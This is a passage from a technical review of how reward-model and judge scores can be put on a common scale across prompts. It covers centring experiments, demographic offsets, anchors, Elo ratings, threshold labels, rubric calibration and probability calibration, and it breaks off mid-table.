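Reward models rely heavily on such guesses. Sun and colleagues point out that a typical data set has only half as many comparisons as answers, because each answer appears in just one comparison. That is far too few to estimate a separate utility for each answer, so one function has to score them all. In a large network, training changes the features as well as the weights, which makes the offsets hard to predict.

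### Do the offsets carry information?

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested whether reward models can select good answers from a pool that covers many prompts. The main pool contained four answers to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each reward model, the researchers kept the 30 per cent of answers that it scored highest (454 answers) and calculated their mean human rating.

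Choosing at random would give a mean of 2.83, and choosing by the human ratings would give 3.73. Six reward models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, achieved 3.20 to 3.33.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then removed the offsets. Two small language models wrote 12 more answers to each prompt, and the researchers subtracted the mean reward of those 12 from each candidate's score. This centring doesn't change the order of the answers to any one prompt. All six reward models selected worse answers after centring, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, whereas the selection should have improved if the offsets were mostly arbitrary.

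The mean rating of the selected answers fell most for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, by 0.33. Centring replaced half of the answers it had selected, and the replacements had a mean rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the answers they replaced.

Some loss is unavoidable, because centred scores measure how much better an answer is than usual for its prompt, rather than how good it is. On an easy prompt, the 12 extra answers are good too, so subtracting their mean penalises every candidate. On IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that software can check, centring lowered the pass rate of the selected answers by 6 to 11 percentage points. On 272 of the 541 IFEval prompts, the six candidate answers either all passed or all failed, so the prompt alone determined whether a candidate passed.

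The effect was weaker for summaries of news articles, where one of the six models lost nothing. In a separate test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski prompted Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to rate the HelpSteer answers and averaged ten ratings of each. Centring reduced the quality of their selections by 0.10 and 0.22 points. Ordinary isolated ratings can therefore also carry useful information about which prompts have better answers. (Even after averaging ten ratings, the two judges tied 36 and 27 per cent of the pairs of answers to the same prompt.)

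On HelpSteer, centring lost the three models trained only on comparisons 0.15 to 0.33 points and the three trained on ratings 0.07 to 0.15, though the theory might suggest that models trained on comparisons would benefit most, since comparisons leave their offsets free. So shared weights seem to generalise fairly well to unseen comparisons, at least on this data.

To avoid using the same answers twice, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also compared the mean reward of half of each prompt's answers with the mean human rating of the other half. Across prompts, these means correlated at 0.22 to 0.31. The mean human ratings of the two halves correlated at only 0.38, so the reward models did not fall far short of what was possible.

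The offsets were still far from perfect. A selection can fall short of the ideal because the scores misorder answers within prompts or because too many answers come from the wrong prompts. On HelpSteer, misordering accounted for 0.04 to 0.06 points of the shortfall, while selecting from the wrong prompts accounted for 0.36 to 0.48. These figures overstate the real errors, because only one person rated each answer and some ratings will have been wrong. But they suggest that a test of within-prompt ranking misses most of the error that can occur when a reward model selects from a pool.

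### Teaching a model the offset

Ratings can supply the information that comparisons leave out. Suppose a reward model learns to predict ratings by minimising its squared error. For the $n$ answers to one prompt, with errors $e_j = r_j - h_j$ between reward and rating, the mean squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar{e})^2 + (\bar{r} - \bar{h})^2$$

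The first part stays the same when we add a constant to every reward for the prompt. The second part is the squared gap between the mean reward and the mean rating, so it determines the offset.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to train three versions of the same model. The first learned from both parts. The second did too, but with the mean ratings shuffled between prompts, so its targets for the second part were wrong. The third learned only from the first part. Everything else was the same, including the starting weights, the order of the data and the number of training steps. They trained each version five times on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts and tested it on 1,123 others. The table shows the results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

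| Mean ratings in training | Pairs in the right order | Mean rating of selected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| Shuffled | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| Left out | 76.1% | 3.226 |

Although the version without mean ratings was the best at ordering answers to the same prompt, it was the worst at selecting from the pool. Its selections were worse than those of the version with the correct means in all five runs, by 0.118 points overall (interval 0.072 to 0.160). The gap was similar, at 0.095 points, for a smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters.

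This is the strongest evidence that offsets matter in practice, because the three versions differed only in what they learned about offsets. The effect is modest, though. A random selection would have averaged 2.850, so even the version that learned nothing about mean ratings achieved about three quarters of the best version's gain. Part of its gain comes from picking the better answers within each prompt, and part probably comes from offsets that the model predicted correctly.

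Another experiment included an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, trained on pairs of answers from HelpSteer2, a later data set. When choosing the best of four answers to each prompt, it did about as well as the model trained on correct ratings, with a difference of 0.016 points that could easily be chance. When selecting from the whole pool, it was 0.180 points worse. A developer who tested the models only on best-of-N selection would have missed this difference.

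Better data selection may not lead to a better language model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one model on data chosen by raw scores and another on data chosen by centred scores, and detected no difference between them. Their judges' verdicts often changed with the order of the answers, so the test might have missed a real difference.

### What moves the offset

On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for almost none of the variation in human ratings, but for 34 to 64 per cent of the variation in the six reward models' scores. This may reflect arbitrary offsets between prompts. It could also arise because answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so a reward model may score them alike even if it ignores the prompt.

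To test this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction. The scores still clustered by original prompt about as strongly as before, with differences between prompts making up 44 to 59 per cent of the variation. But on HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's mean reward and its mean human rating fell from 0.40–0.58 with the real prompts to between −0.03 and 0.15 with the generic one. The part of the offset that tracks human ratings therefore seems to depend on scoring each answer together with its real prompt.

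They also scored each answer under four randomly chosen wrong prompts. On HelpSteer2, scores fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average, and the true prompt gave the highest score of the five for 88 to 99 per cent of answers. Comparisons between two answers to the same prompt don't determine how an answer should score under another prompt, so the models must have learned to reward relevance and generalized this to cases the comparisons don't determine. Swapping one wrong prompt for another changed an answer's score about as much as swapping the answer did.

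Some of this movement in scores is unrelated to quality. When the researchers split the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts into a shorter and a longer half, all 17 reward models they tested gave lower average scores to answers in the longer half. The gap was up to 0.39 standard deviations, although people rated the answers in both halves about equally helpful.

Demir and colleagues ran a cleaner test because they kept the answer fixed. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was Black or white, or female or male, which should not affect the advice. They then used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to score identical answers under both prompts. They left out answers whose text would change if words such as "she" or "Black" were swapped.

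| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Mean advantage of the white or male prompt | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Share of answers scoring higher under the white or male prompt | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Mean advantage for answers written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Mean advantage for answers written for the Black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

Averaging the last two rows gives a constant advantage of about 0.24 for white and male prompts. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt do not determine this kind of offset. The shift is small, since under Bradley-Terry a gap of 0.24 between two answers to one prompt would give the higher-scoring one only a 56 per cent chance of winning. But anyone who filters answers with a fixed threshold would sometimes accept an answer for a white user and reject the same answer for a Black one.

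Half the difference between the last two rows is 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. Demir and colleagues interpret this as a bonus that an answer gets when it is scored under the prompt it was written for. GRPO cancels the constant advantage, which applies to every answer in the group, but it can't cancel the bonus, which favours some answers to a prompt over others. In their experiments, ordinary GRPO made a model more helpful but also increased the differences in how it treated demographic groups.

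Their most effective remedy is to score both sets of answers under the same prompt. To compare answers written for a woman with answers written for a man, they change gendered words in the second set, such as "he" to "she", then score both sets under the woman's prompt. Any offset from the prompt then applies equally to both sets. This works only because the two prompts are nearly identical, so an answer to one can be edited to fit the other. The same method couldn't compare answers to a request for a proof with answers to a request for a poem.

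### Thresholds and leaderboards

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also checked how well a fixed threshold transfers to new prompts. They set the threshold to keep 30 per cent of answers on one half of the HelpSteer prompts. On the other half, it kept 26 to 35 per cent, which is close enough for many purposes. On HelpSteer2, the same thresholds kept 46 to 60 per cent for five of the six models.

That doesn't prove the zero had moved, because the HelpSteer2 answers may have been better. Those that passed had mean human ratings of 3.2 to 3.4, about the same as on HelpSteer, but different people rated the two data sets, so these means may not be comparable either. For one model, the share of accepted answers with a rating below 2 rose from 0.4 to 8 per cent, so its threshold protected less well against bad answers.

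Comparing language models on different prompts has similar risks. The researchers gave each of five language models one of four mixes of prompts, chosen at random, and ranked the models by their mean reward. They repeated this 20 times. With some reward models, the ranking always matched the one from the full set of prompts, but with the worst reward model, it differed in 12 of the 20 trials. Giving every language model the same prompts removes this problem and takes no extra work.

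### Two reward models, two units

Scores from different reward models may not share even a rough unit. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) measured gender bias by scoring sentences about people in 60 occupations, once with a female pronoun and once with a male one. The average size of the gap for an occupation was 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM-8B.

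Those figures don't show how much more biased Eurus is than ArmoRM. Eurus's average gap is more than ten thousand times as large, but its scores also spread over a much wider range, so almost any difference between two sentences is a large number on its scale. Ghazaryan and Dönmez therefore counted how often each model scored the female version higher, which doesn't depend on the scale. Eurus did so about 65 per cent of the time and ArmoRM about 51 per cent. By this measure, the most biased of the five models they studied closely was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored the male version higher about 73 per cent of the time, though its average gap was only 1.253.

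But counting ignores the size of each preference. A model that always favours one pronoun slightly looks worse than one that favours it strongly in two thirds of cases. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of the model's scores keeps some of the information about size, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski do this when they report the effect of wrong prompts. The result then depends on the answers used to calculate the standard deviation, and if these range from excellent to nonsense, every gap will look small.

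The same difference in units affects averages of scores from different reward models. In a plain average of Eurus and ArmoRM scores, the Eurus score would determine almost every choice.

### Asking people to compare across prompts

If the offsets are missing because answers to different prompts are never compared, one solution is to collect such comparisons, as Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024. In their set-up, a language model turns each pair of prompt and answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a single function turns any embedding into a reward. The two answers in a comparison can therefore respond to different prompts, and Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in the usual practice of requiring the same prompt.

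Mathematically, such comparisons are enough to put scores for different prompts on a common scale. In the example of prompts A and B, a hundred comparisons of B's worst answer with A's best would give the difference between their zero points with a standard error of about 0.23. If prompts are linked only in a chain, the errors accumulate, and the standard error after 25 such links would be about 1.1. A function shared by all prompts could reduce the number of comparisons needed, if it has the right form.

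The harder question is whether people can make these comparisons. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators add a personal bias to each answer's true utility, and that these biases are distributed so that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. They state this for two answers to the same prompt. Extending it to different prompts assumes that annotators can judge whether a flawless answer to a trivial question is better than a mostly correct answer to a hard one, and that these judgments are no noisier than those within a single prompt. If they were twice as noisy, a true utility gap of 1 between answers to different prompts would look like a gap of 0.5.

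Annotators might also favour the more interesting question, regardless of how good the answers are. The fitted offsets would then partly reflect how much annotators like each prompt. Clear instructions could help, for example by asking which of the two users would be more satisfied, but they would also determine what the common scale measures.

More recent work has tried to learn offsets from other kinds of data. WildReward-8B learned from signs of satisfaction in users' conversations, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that it selected about as well as their other reward models. It also lost 0.17 points when they centred its scores, so its offsets contained useful information.

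Ratings and satisfaction labels give different prompts a common zero only if raters use the same zero for every prompt. In HelpSteer, where annotators rated each answer independently, 26 per cent of the variation in ratings lay between prompts. In HelpSteer2, where they rated the answers in sequence, the share was about 0 per cent. HelpSteer2's annotators may have judged the answers to each prompt against one another, as range-frequency theory would predict, and so removed the differences between prompts from their ratings. But the two data sets also used different raters and different sources of answers, so the comparison can't show whether these or the rating procedure caused the drop.

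## Can anchors give scores a common scale?

HelpSteer2's annotators never rated the same thing under two prompts, so we can't tell from their ratings whether the zero point of their scale shifted between prompts. An anchor is a fixed item, threshold or criterion presented to the judge in every context. If the judge's verdict on the anchor changes, the scale has probably shifted.

Suppose a judge's scores follow $s = \alpha_c + \tau_c q$, where $q$ is quality, $\alpha_c$ is the offset in context $c$ and $\tau_c$ is the unit. Give one anchor a quality of 0 and a better anchor a quality of 1. If the judge scores them $s_0$ and $s_1$, then $\alpha_c = s_0$ and $\tau_c = s_1 - s_0$, so any other item in that context has quality

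$$q = \frac{s - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}$$

Suppose a strict reviewer gives the two anchors 3 and 5, and gives program X a 6. A lenient reviewer gives the same anchors 5 and 9, and gives program Y an 8. Without anchors, Y leads by 2 points. If we use only the lower anchor, X and Y tie because each is 3 points above it. If we use both, setting the lower anchor to 0 and the upper to 1, X has a quality of 1.5 and Y has 0.75, so X is better.

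Assigning the anchors 0 and 1 is a convention, like assigning 0 and 100 to the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale. Each anchor only has to have the same quality in every context. Two anchors are enough only if scores rise linearly with quality. If $f_c$ is curved, each anchor fixes it at only one point. On a saturated scale, the judge may give both anchors a 10, and then the formula divides by zero. Random error in an anchor's score also shifts every other score in that context, so the anchors are worth rating several times.

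Anchors are easiest to use across judges, since every judge can score the same program. They are harder to find across prompts. A program that sorts a list doesn't try to find the shortest path through a graph, so it can't be the anchor for both problems. One option is to give each prompt its own reference answer and assume that the references are equally good. Another is to ask the same question about every answer, such as whether it does what the prompt asked.

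### Fictional people as anchors

Survey researchers developed anchors because two groups may use the same words differently, a problem Bond and Lang later raised about happiness. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican ones, even though China had no competitive national elections and Mexican voters had recently voted out a party that had governed for about seventy years.

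The respondents also rated several anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of fictional people. One person lacked clean drinking water, couldn't vote and suffered in silence. Another had the same problem but supported an opposition candidate who promised to fix it. When King and colleagues compared people's answers about themselves with their ratings of the vignettes, the order of the two countries reversed.

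The simplest version of the method records only where people place themselves relative to the vignettes. Someone who claims "a lot of say" but thinks a fictional person has "unlimited say" ranks below that person, while someone who claims "little say" but gives the same fictional person "no say at all" ranks above. This works for any increasing $f_c$, even a curved one, because it uses only the order of each respondent's own ratings. The result is coarse, though, since one vignette gives three positions (below, level and above) and five give eleven. King and colleagues also fitted a model of how the thresholds between answers vary with people's characteristics, so that only some respondents need to rate the vignettes.

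The method depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the scale in the same way for themselves and for the fictional people. People who judge themselves more strictly than they judge the fictional people violate this assumption. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of the quality in question. If people in one country read more influence into all the vignettes than people in the other, their corrected answers will be too low by that amount, and the error can't be detected from their ratings.

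Both assumptions also matter for language-model judges. A judge that favours its own style will score inconsistently if the reference answers come from its own model family and the candidates don't. The counterpart of vignette equivalence fails if the reference answers are better on some prompts than on others.

### Reference models and reference answers

In Chatbot Arena, people see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. A Bradley-Terry fit then gives each model $i$ a utility $u_i$. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, convert these utilities to the Elo scale familiar from chess:

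$$\text{Elo}_i = 1500 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,u_i$$

Only differences between ratings matter, and the choice of 1500 is a convention. A 100-point lead means winning 64 per cent of the time, and a 200-point lead means 76 per cent.

Many automated benchmarks replace the network of opponents with one fixed model and report each candidate's win rate against it. This gives every candidate the same anchor, but the win rates depend heavily on the choice of anchor. Suppose two candidates have utilities of 0 and 1. Against a baseline with a utility of 5, they win 0.7 and 1.8 per cent of comparisons. Against a baseline of 0.5, they win 38 and 62 per cent. With 500 comparisons per candidate, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors in the first case and 8 in the second. A baseline far above or below the candidates therefore provides little evidence about their order.

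A single baseline can also give the wrong order when preferences are intransitive. If model A beats model B, B beats the baseline and the baseline beats A, then B gets the higher win rate even though A beats B. Kargi and Salinas therefore compare each model with several opponents.

A fixed anchor also does not make different judges agree. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, Gemini-2.5's win rate fell from 79.0 to 49.1 per cent when the judge changed, which moved the model from second place to eighth. Both judges used the same anchor, so they must have disagreed about how the models compare with it.

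Even with several opponents, the unit can be wrong. Kargi and Salinas had eight language models each judge about 25,000 pairs of answers from 55 models that people had already ranked by voting. The judges mostly recovered the human order, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.98, but their Elo ratings were off by 27.5 to 63.4 points on average. Strong models tended to come out too high and weak ones too low, as if the judges were using a smaller unit than the human voters.

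Kargi and Salinas favour the explanation that the fit treats a win by 9 to 8 the same as a win by 8 to 2. They replaced each verdict with a probability of winning, $\sigma(\beta d)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $d$ is the gap between the judge's scores and $\beta$ sets how strongly the gap affects the probability. If $\beta$ were 0.5, a 1-point lead would give a probability of 62 per cent and a 6-point lead 95 per cent. This reduced the average error on held-out models to 17.9 points, using human votes on other models to set the scale but none on the model being rated.

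An arena puts models on a common scale, averaged over many prompts. Putting single answers on a common scale requires references for each prompt. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides them for a benchmark that tests whether language models can write as people did between 1831 and 1930. One question asks what an American Quaker periodical could have said in the 1860s about the treatment of Native Americans. Many answers would be acceptable. The researchers had earlier found that readers could pick out authentic historical passages in head-to-head comparisons but couldn't necessarily rate passages alone.

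For each of 346 such questions, the benchmark has at least one authentic passage and three to seven flawed answers. A language model compares every pair of these references, and a Bradley-Terry fit places them on a scale of utility. The judge then places a new answer on that scale by comparing it with the references. Where a question had several authentic passages, Underwood and colleagues held one out and scored it as if a model had written it. They set the conversion from utilities to scores so that these held-out passages average 0.90. A score near 0.9 therefore means roughly "as good as a real passage from the period". Underwood and colleagues stress that the references must include answers of middling quality, for the same reason that a baseline shouldn't be far from the candidates in quality.

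This anchor is more plausible than most, because authentic passages are arguably equally authentic on every question. But fixing their average score at 0.90 doesn't show that they should score 0.90 on each question.

Language models can write the references instead. In *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025), a judge compares each summary with several machine-written summaries of the same article and turns the results into an absolute score. These scores agreed with human ratings about as well as scores from methods that compare the candidate summaries with one another. The paper recommends its scores for uses that need a threshold, but its main measure is the average correlation within each article, which would stay the same if a different constant were added to each article's scores.

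Machine-written references vary in quality with the prompt, which makes them risky anchors. The centring that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested had this problem because it in effect used two small language models as the anchor.

### Two thresholds for two unknowns

Reward models that predict a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer have both a free zero and a free unit. Fang and colleagues remove both by asking whether each answer's utility clears two fixed thresholds, $t_1 < t_2$. Under the model, the answer clears threshold $k$ with probability

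$$q_k = \Phi\left(\frac{r - t_k}{s}\right)$$

Let $z_k$ be the number whose cumulative normal probability is $q_k$. Then $r - t_1 = s z_1$ and $r - t_2 = s z_2$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$s = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = t_1 + s z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer clears them with probabilities 0.84 and 0.50. Then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the standard deviation and the mean are both about 1. If another answer clears them with probabilities 0.69 and 0.50, $z_1$ is about 0.5 and $z_2$ is still 0, so the standard deviation is about 2 and the mean is again about 1. People disagree more about the second answer, although they value both equally on average.

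One threshold wouldn't be enough. A 0.84 probability of exceeding 0 shows only that the mean equals the standard deviation, so both could be 1 or both could be 10.

The two probabilities determine $r$ and $s$ for each answer without any comparisons. In practice, each answer has only one label per threshold, so the reward model has to estimate the probabilities by generalising from similar answers. Fang and colleagues train it on comparisons and threshold labels together. In simulations with known true values, this method recovered both the means and the standard deviations, but training on comparisons alone didn't. The method also improved reward modelling, reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection on four data sets with divided human preferences.

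Those data sets didn't contain threshold labels, so Fang and colleagues made them from the scores of another reward model or a judge. They put the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of all the scores in the training data. This fixes the new model's zero and unit only relative to those scores. If the other reward model scores every answer to long prompts lower, more of those answers will fall below both thresholds, and the new model will learn the same offset.

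The labels also differ from the ones in the proof. There, an answer's label depends on whether a randomly drawn utility clears the threshold, so people who disagree about the answer give it different labels. But a reward model that gives each answer a single score always gives that answer the same label. The apparent variation in these labels therefore comes partly from the new model's difficulty in predicting the old scores, which isn't the same as disagreement between people.

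### Five questions for every document

Schmidt and colleagues anchor scores with questions instead of reference answers. Their method, Rubric-Calibrated Preferences, uses a tournament to order the documents for each search query and five yes/no questions to set the common scale.

In the tournament, a language model reads ten documents at a time and scores each from −5 to +5. Schmidt and colleagues keep only the differences between scores in the same group, convert them to preference probabilities and fit a Bradley-Terry utility $u_i$ to each document. For the main collections, each query has 150 documents and takes 216 model calls. The model scores many groups twice, the second time with the documents in reverse order, and later groups concentrate on documents whose ranking is uncertain.

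The judge then answers the five questions about every document. It still reads ten documents at a time, but has instructions to assess each one on its own. These answers follow a model from item response theory, which testing agencies use to compare students who have taken different exams. The chance that document $i$ passes question $k$ is

$$P(i \text{ passes } k) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k(\theta_i - \beta_k)\big)$$

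Here $\theta_i$ is the document's relevance, which corresponds to a student's ability in an exam. The difficulty $\beta_k$ is the relevance at which a document passes half the time, and the discrimination $\gamma_k$ sets how sharply the pass rate rises around that point. The table shows the values for NanoBEIR, a group of 13 search collections.

| Question about the document | Difficulty | Discrimination |
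|---|---|---|
| Is its topic clearly related to the query? | −2.57 | 1.17 |
| Does it contain specific, useful information? | −2.00 | 1.05 |
| Does it discuss the particular thing the query names? | −0.25 | 0.94 |
| Does it directly answer the main question? | 0.71 | 1.16 |
| Does it treat the topic in depth? | 4.12 | 0.69 |

All queries share these ten numbers. Each query $j$ has its own offset and scale, which convert its tournament utilities into relevance:

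$$\theta_i = \tau_j u_i + \alpha_j$$

To see how the questions determine $\tau_j$ and $\alpha_j$, suppose that on one query, documents with a utility of 2 pass the topic question half the time, and documents with a utility of 4 pass the direct-answer question half the time. Their relevance must then be −2.57 and 0.71, respectively. Relevance rises by 3.28 when utility rises by 2, so $\tau_j$ is 3.28 / 2, or 1.64, and $\alpha_j$ is 0.71 − 1.64 × 4, or −5.85.

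Suppose the same pass rates occur at utilities of 1 and 4 on another query. Then $\tau_j$ is 1.09 and $\alpha_j$ is −3.66. A document with a utility of 3 has a 22 per cent chance of directly answering this query, compared with 13 per cent for the first query.

Because the fit restricts $\tau_j$ to positive values, calibration keeps the tournament's order within each query and can't correct mistakes in it. The questions couldn't replace the tournament because they leave many ties. If every document that passes a hard question also passes the easier ones, and the judge answers each question once, there are only six possible results, so at least 25 of the 150 documents must have the same result.

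The tournament's comparisons order the documents, but the common scale comes entirely from judgements about one document at a time. These judgements are also reference-free, since the judge has no model answer. This counts against the broad claim in *V1* that judgements made without a comparison lack a common scale. A judge may be less able to shift its standard when answering a narrow yes/no question than when giving a score from 1 to 10.

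### How much the calibration helped

The scale $\tau_j$ is the stretching factor that varied about threefold between queries, though some of that spread is estimation error. Schmidt and colleagues first checked the fitted pass rates against the judge's own 486,750 answers. Converting raw tournament utilities directly into probabilities gave an average calibration error of 0.371, which the full model reduced to 0.017.

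That drop doesn't show that queries need separate scales, because a simpler model, with one curve per question shared by all queries, had an even lower error of 0.007. Average calibration error can be low even when queries differ. If documents with the same utility pass a question 20 per cent of the time on one query and 80 per cent on another, a model that predicts 50 per cent for both has no calibration error on average, because its mistakes cancel out.

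The Brier score, which is the squared error of the predictions, does detect such mistakes. In this example, it would be 0.25 for the pooled prediction and 0.16 for the correct ones. On NanoBEIR, the model with separate scales had the lower Brier score on 97.8 per cent of queries.

Human grades are a better test because the fit didn't use them. 46 annotators graded 2,268 documents from three groups of collections, without seeing any scores. As described earlier, the correlation with these grades across queries rose from 0.538 to 0.795. The next table gives the correlation between the scores and grades of individual documents, with all queries pooled. The middle column shows the result of instead giving each query's utilities the same mean and standard deviation.

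| Collections | Raw utilities | Standardised for each query | Calibrated with the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBEIR | 0.641 | 0.515 | 0.830 |
| BRIGHT | 0.681 | 0.646 | 0.753 |
| ViDoRe v3 | 0.693 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

Standardising the scores made them less comparable than leaving them unchanged, because it assumes that every query has equally good documents and an equal spread. The questions can show where that assumption is false.

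Some of the agreement with the annotators came from the study's design, since they answered four questions that closely resembled the judge's. Schmidt and colleagues also used older grades from assessors at NIST, the US standards agency, who had followed their own guidelines. Calibration also raised the pooled correlation with these more independent grades, but by much less. The gain was 0.031 for the 2019 queries, which could be chance, and 0.054 for the 2020 queries.

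### When the anchor changes its meaning

The calibration assumes that each question is equally hard on every query. Suppose instead that all five are easier by an amount $d$ on queries about famous people, perhaps because the judge is more generous there. Then

$$\tau_j u_i + \alpha_j - (\beta_k - d) = \tau_j u_i + (\alpha_j + d) - \beta_k$$

so the fit adds $d$ to the query's offset and makes its documents look more relevant than they are. The judge's answers can't reveal the error, just as survey answers can't reveal that one country reads all the vignettes differently.

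If only some of the questions become easier, their order or spacing changes, so the data can show it. This happened between collections. The question about depth had a difficulty of 4.12 on NanoBEIR, 2.50 on BRIGHT and 7.27 on the collections that NIST graded. On the NIST collections, documents also passed the question about the particular thing named in the query more easily than the one about useful information. Within NanoBEIR, the questions still carried over fairly well. Schmidt and colleagues fixed the difficulties and discriminations using all but one collection, then fitted only the offsets and scales on the remaining one. This predicted the remaining collection's answers far better than average pass rates did.

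Questions also have to cover the range where the documents lie. In a test of 16 sets of questions, 19 of the 20 cases where two search systems swapped ranks came from sets with only easy or only hard questions, and the other came from a set that ignored the query. No reasonable set of questions reversed a pair that the original set had clearly separated. But this is only weak evidence about the common scale, because the measure divides each system's result by the best possible result for that query, which removes most of the differences between queries.

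If every document for a query fails all five questions, we can tell from the answers that the documents are poor but not how poor. The fitted offset then depends on the prior, the fit's starting assumption about likely values. A similar problem would arise with sixteen programs that all fail every question in a rubric. Schmidt and colleagues suggest using their method for verifiers and model arenas, but tested it only on search.

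### Carrying a scale to new judgements

Adding documents to a query means collecting new answers and refitting the model, which can change the earlier scores. Schmidt and colleagues therefore treat scores as comparable only within one fit. A lasting threshold needs a scale that holds on new data. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) tested this for a different kind of score.

An embedding model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and the cosine between two lists measures how similar the sentences are. Six models ranked pairs of sentences about equally well, but the same cosine corresponded to very different human ratings depending on the model. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 (out of 1) with one model and 0.189 with another. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5 per cent of pairs with one model and 84.5 per cent with another.

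Tacheny used 5,749 human-rated pairs as anchors and fitted an increasing curve for each model to convert its cosine similarities to the human rating scale. On new pairs from the same benchmark, a threshold of 0.8 then worked almost equally well for every model. Between 79 and 86 per cent of the accepted pairs were truly similar, compared with 29 to 73 per cent before calibration.

The same curves did worse on data sets that different people had rated under different instructions. In STR-2022, annotators repeatedly picked the most and least related of four pairs, and the researchers derived ratings from these choices. The table shows the average calibration error for three of the six models.

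| Model | Same benchmark, raw | Same benchmark, calibrated | STR-2022, raw | STR-2022, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.046 | 0.140 |
| bge-base | 0.220 | 0.025 | 0.159 | 0.115 |
| e5-base | 0.354 | 0.016 | 0.340 | 0.140 |

On STR-2022 and another data set, SICK-R, three of the six models did worse with calibrated scores than with uncalibrated ones. The calibrated scores were generally too low on both. Tacheny suspects this is because the original raters judged whether two sentences say the same thing, while the raters for these data sets judged whether the sentences are related, which is an easier standard to meet. The data sets also contain different sentences from the original, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the sentences from that of the instructions.

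The six models still agreed with one another much better than before. On STR-2022, the average gap between two models' scores for the same pair fell from 0.232 to about 0.08, because the error moved all of them in the same direction. Fitting several judges to one set of human grades could likewise let a developer replace one judge with another and keep the same threshold. The developer would still need to check the threshold against new grades whenever the task or the raters' instructions changed. Because each judge would have a single curve for all prompts, an answer that scored too high because of its prompt would still score too high.

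## Is a calibrated probability of correctness a common scale?

When an answer is either right or wrong, its score can be the probability that it is correct. This probability is on an absolute scale and needs no reference answer or rubric.

A calibrated probability is a common scale across different kinds of prompts only if it matches the success rate on each kind separately. Suppose a verifier gives 0.8 to 100 programs for string problems and 100 for graph problems, and 95 of the first group and 65 of the second work. Overall, 80 per cent of the programs work, so the verifier is calibrated on the whole collection. But if a company submits every program scoring at least 0.8, seven times as many graph programs as string programs will fail.

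### Three measures

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between the average prediction and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{m}\,\left|\bar{p}_j - \bar{y}_j\right|$$

Here $m$ is the number of predictions, $n_j$ the number in bin $j$, $\bar{p}_j$ their average stated probability and $\bar{y}_j$ the share that are correct. In the example above, the ECE is zero.

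Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any increasing transformation of them leaves it unchanged.

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), combines the two. If $n_k$ answers get the probability $p_k$, a share $\bar{y}_k$ of them are correct, and $\bar{y}$ is the share correct overall, then

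$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{m}(p_k - \bar{y}_k)^2 - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{m}(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2 + \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second is resolution, which grows as the verifier separates answers into groups with different success rates. The third depends only on how many answers are correct, so the verifier can't change it.

### Calibrated scores that can't choose, and the reverse

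Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 80 per cent of answers correct, and half are hard, with 20 per cent correct. A verifier that gives 0.8 to every answer to an easy prompt and 0.2 to every answer to a hard one is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25, or 0.16, well below the 0.25 it would get by giving every answer 0.5. But all answers to the same prompt get the same score, so best-of-N selection picks among them at random.

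A second scorer rates answers to two prompts, and half the answers to each prompt are correct. It gives correct answers 0.4 and wrong ones 0.3 on the first prompt, and 0.9 and 0.8 on the second. The highest-scored answer to each prompt is always correct, but a threshold of 0.5 would accept every answer to the second prompt and none to the first.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC over all prompts | Right-wrong pairs in the right order, same prompt |
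|---|---|---|---|---|
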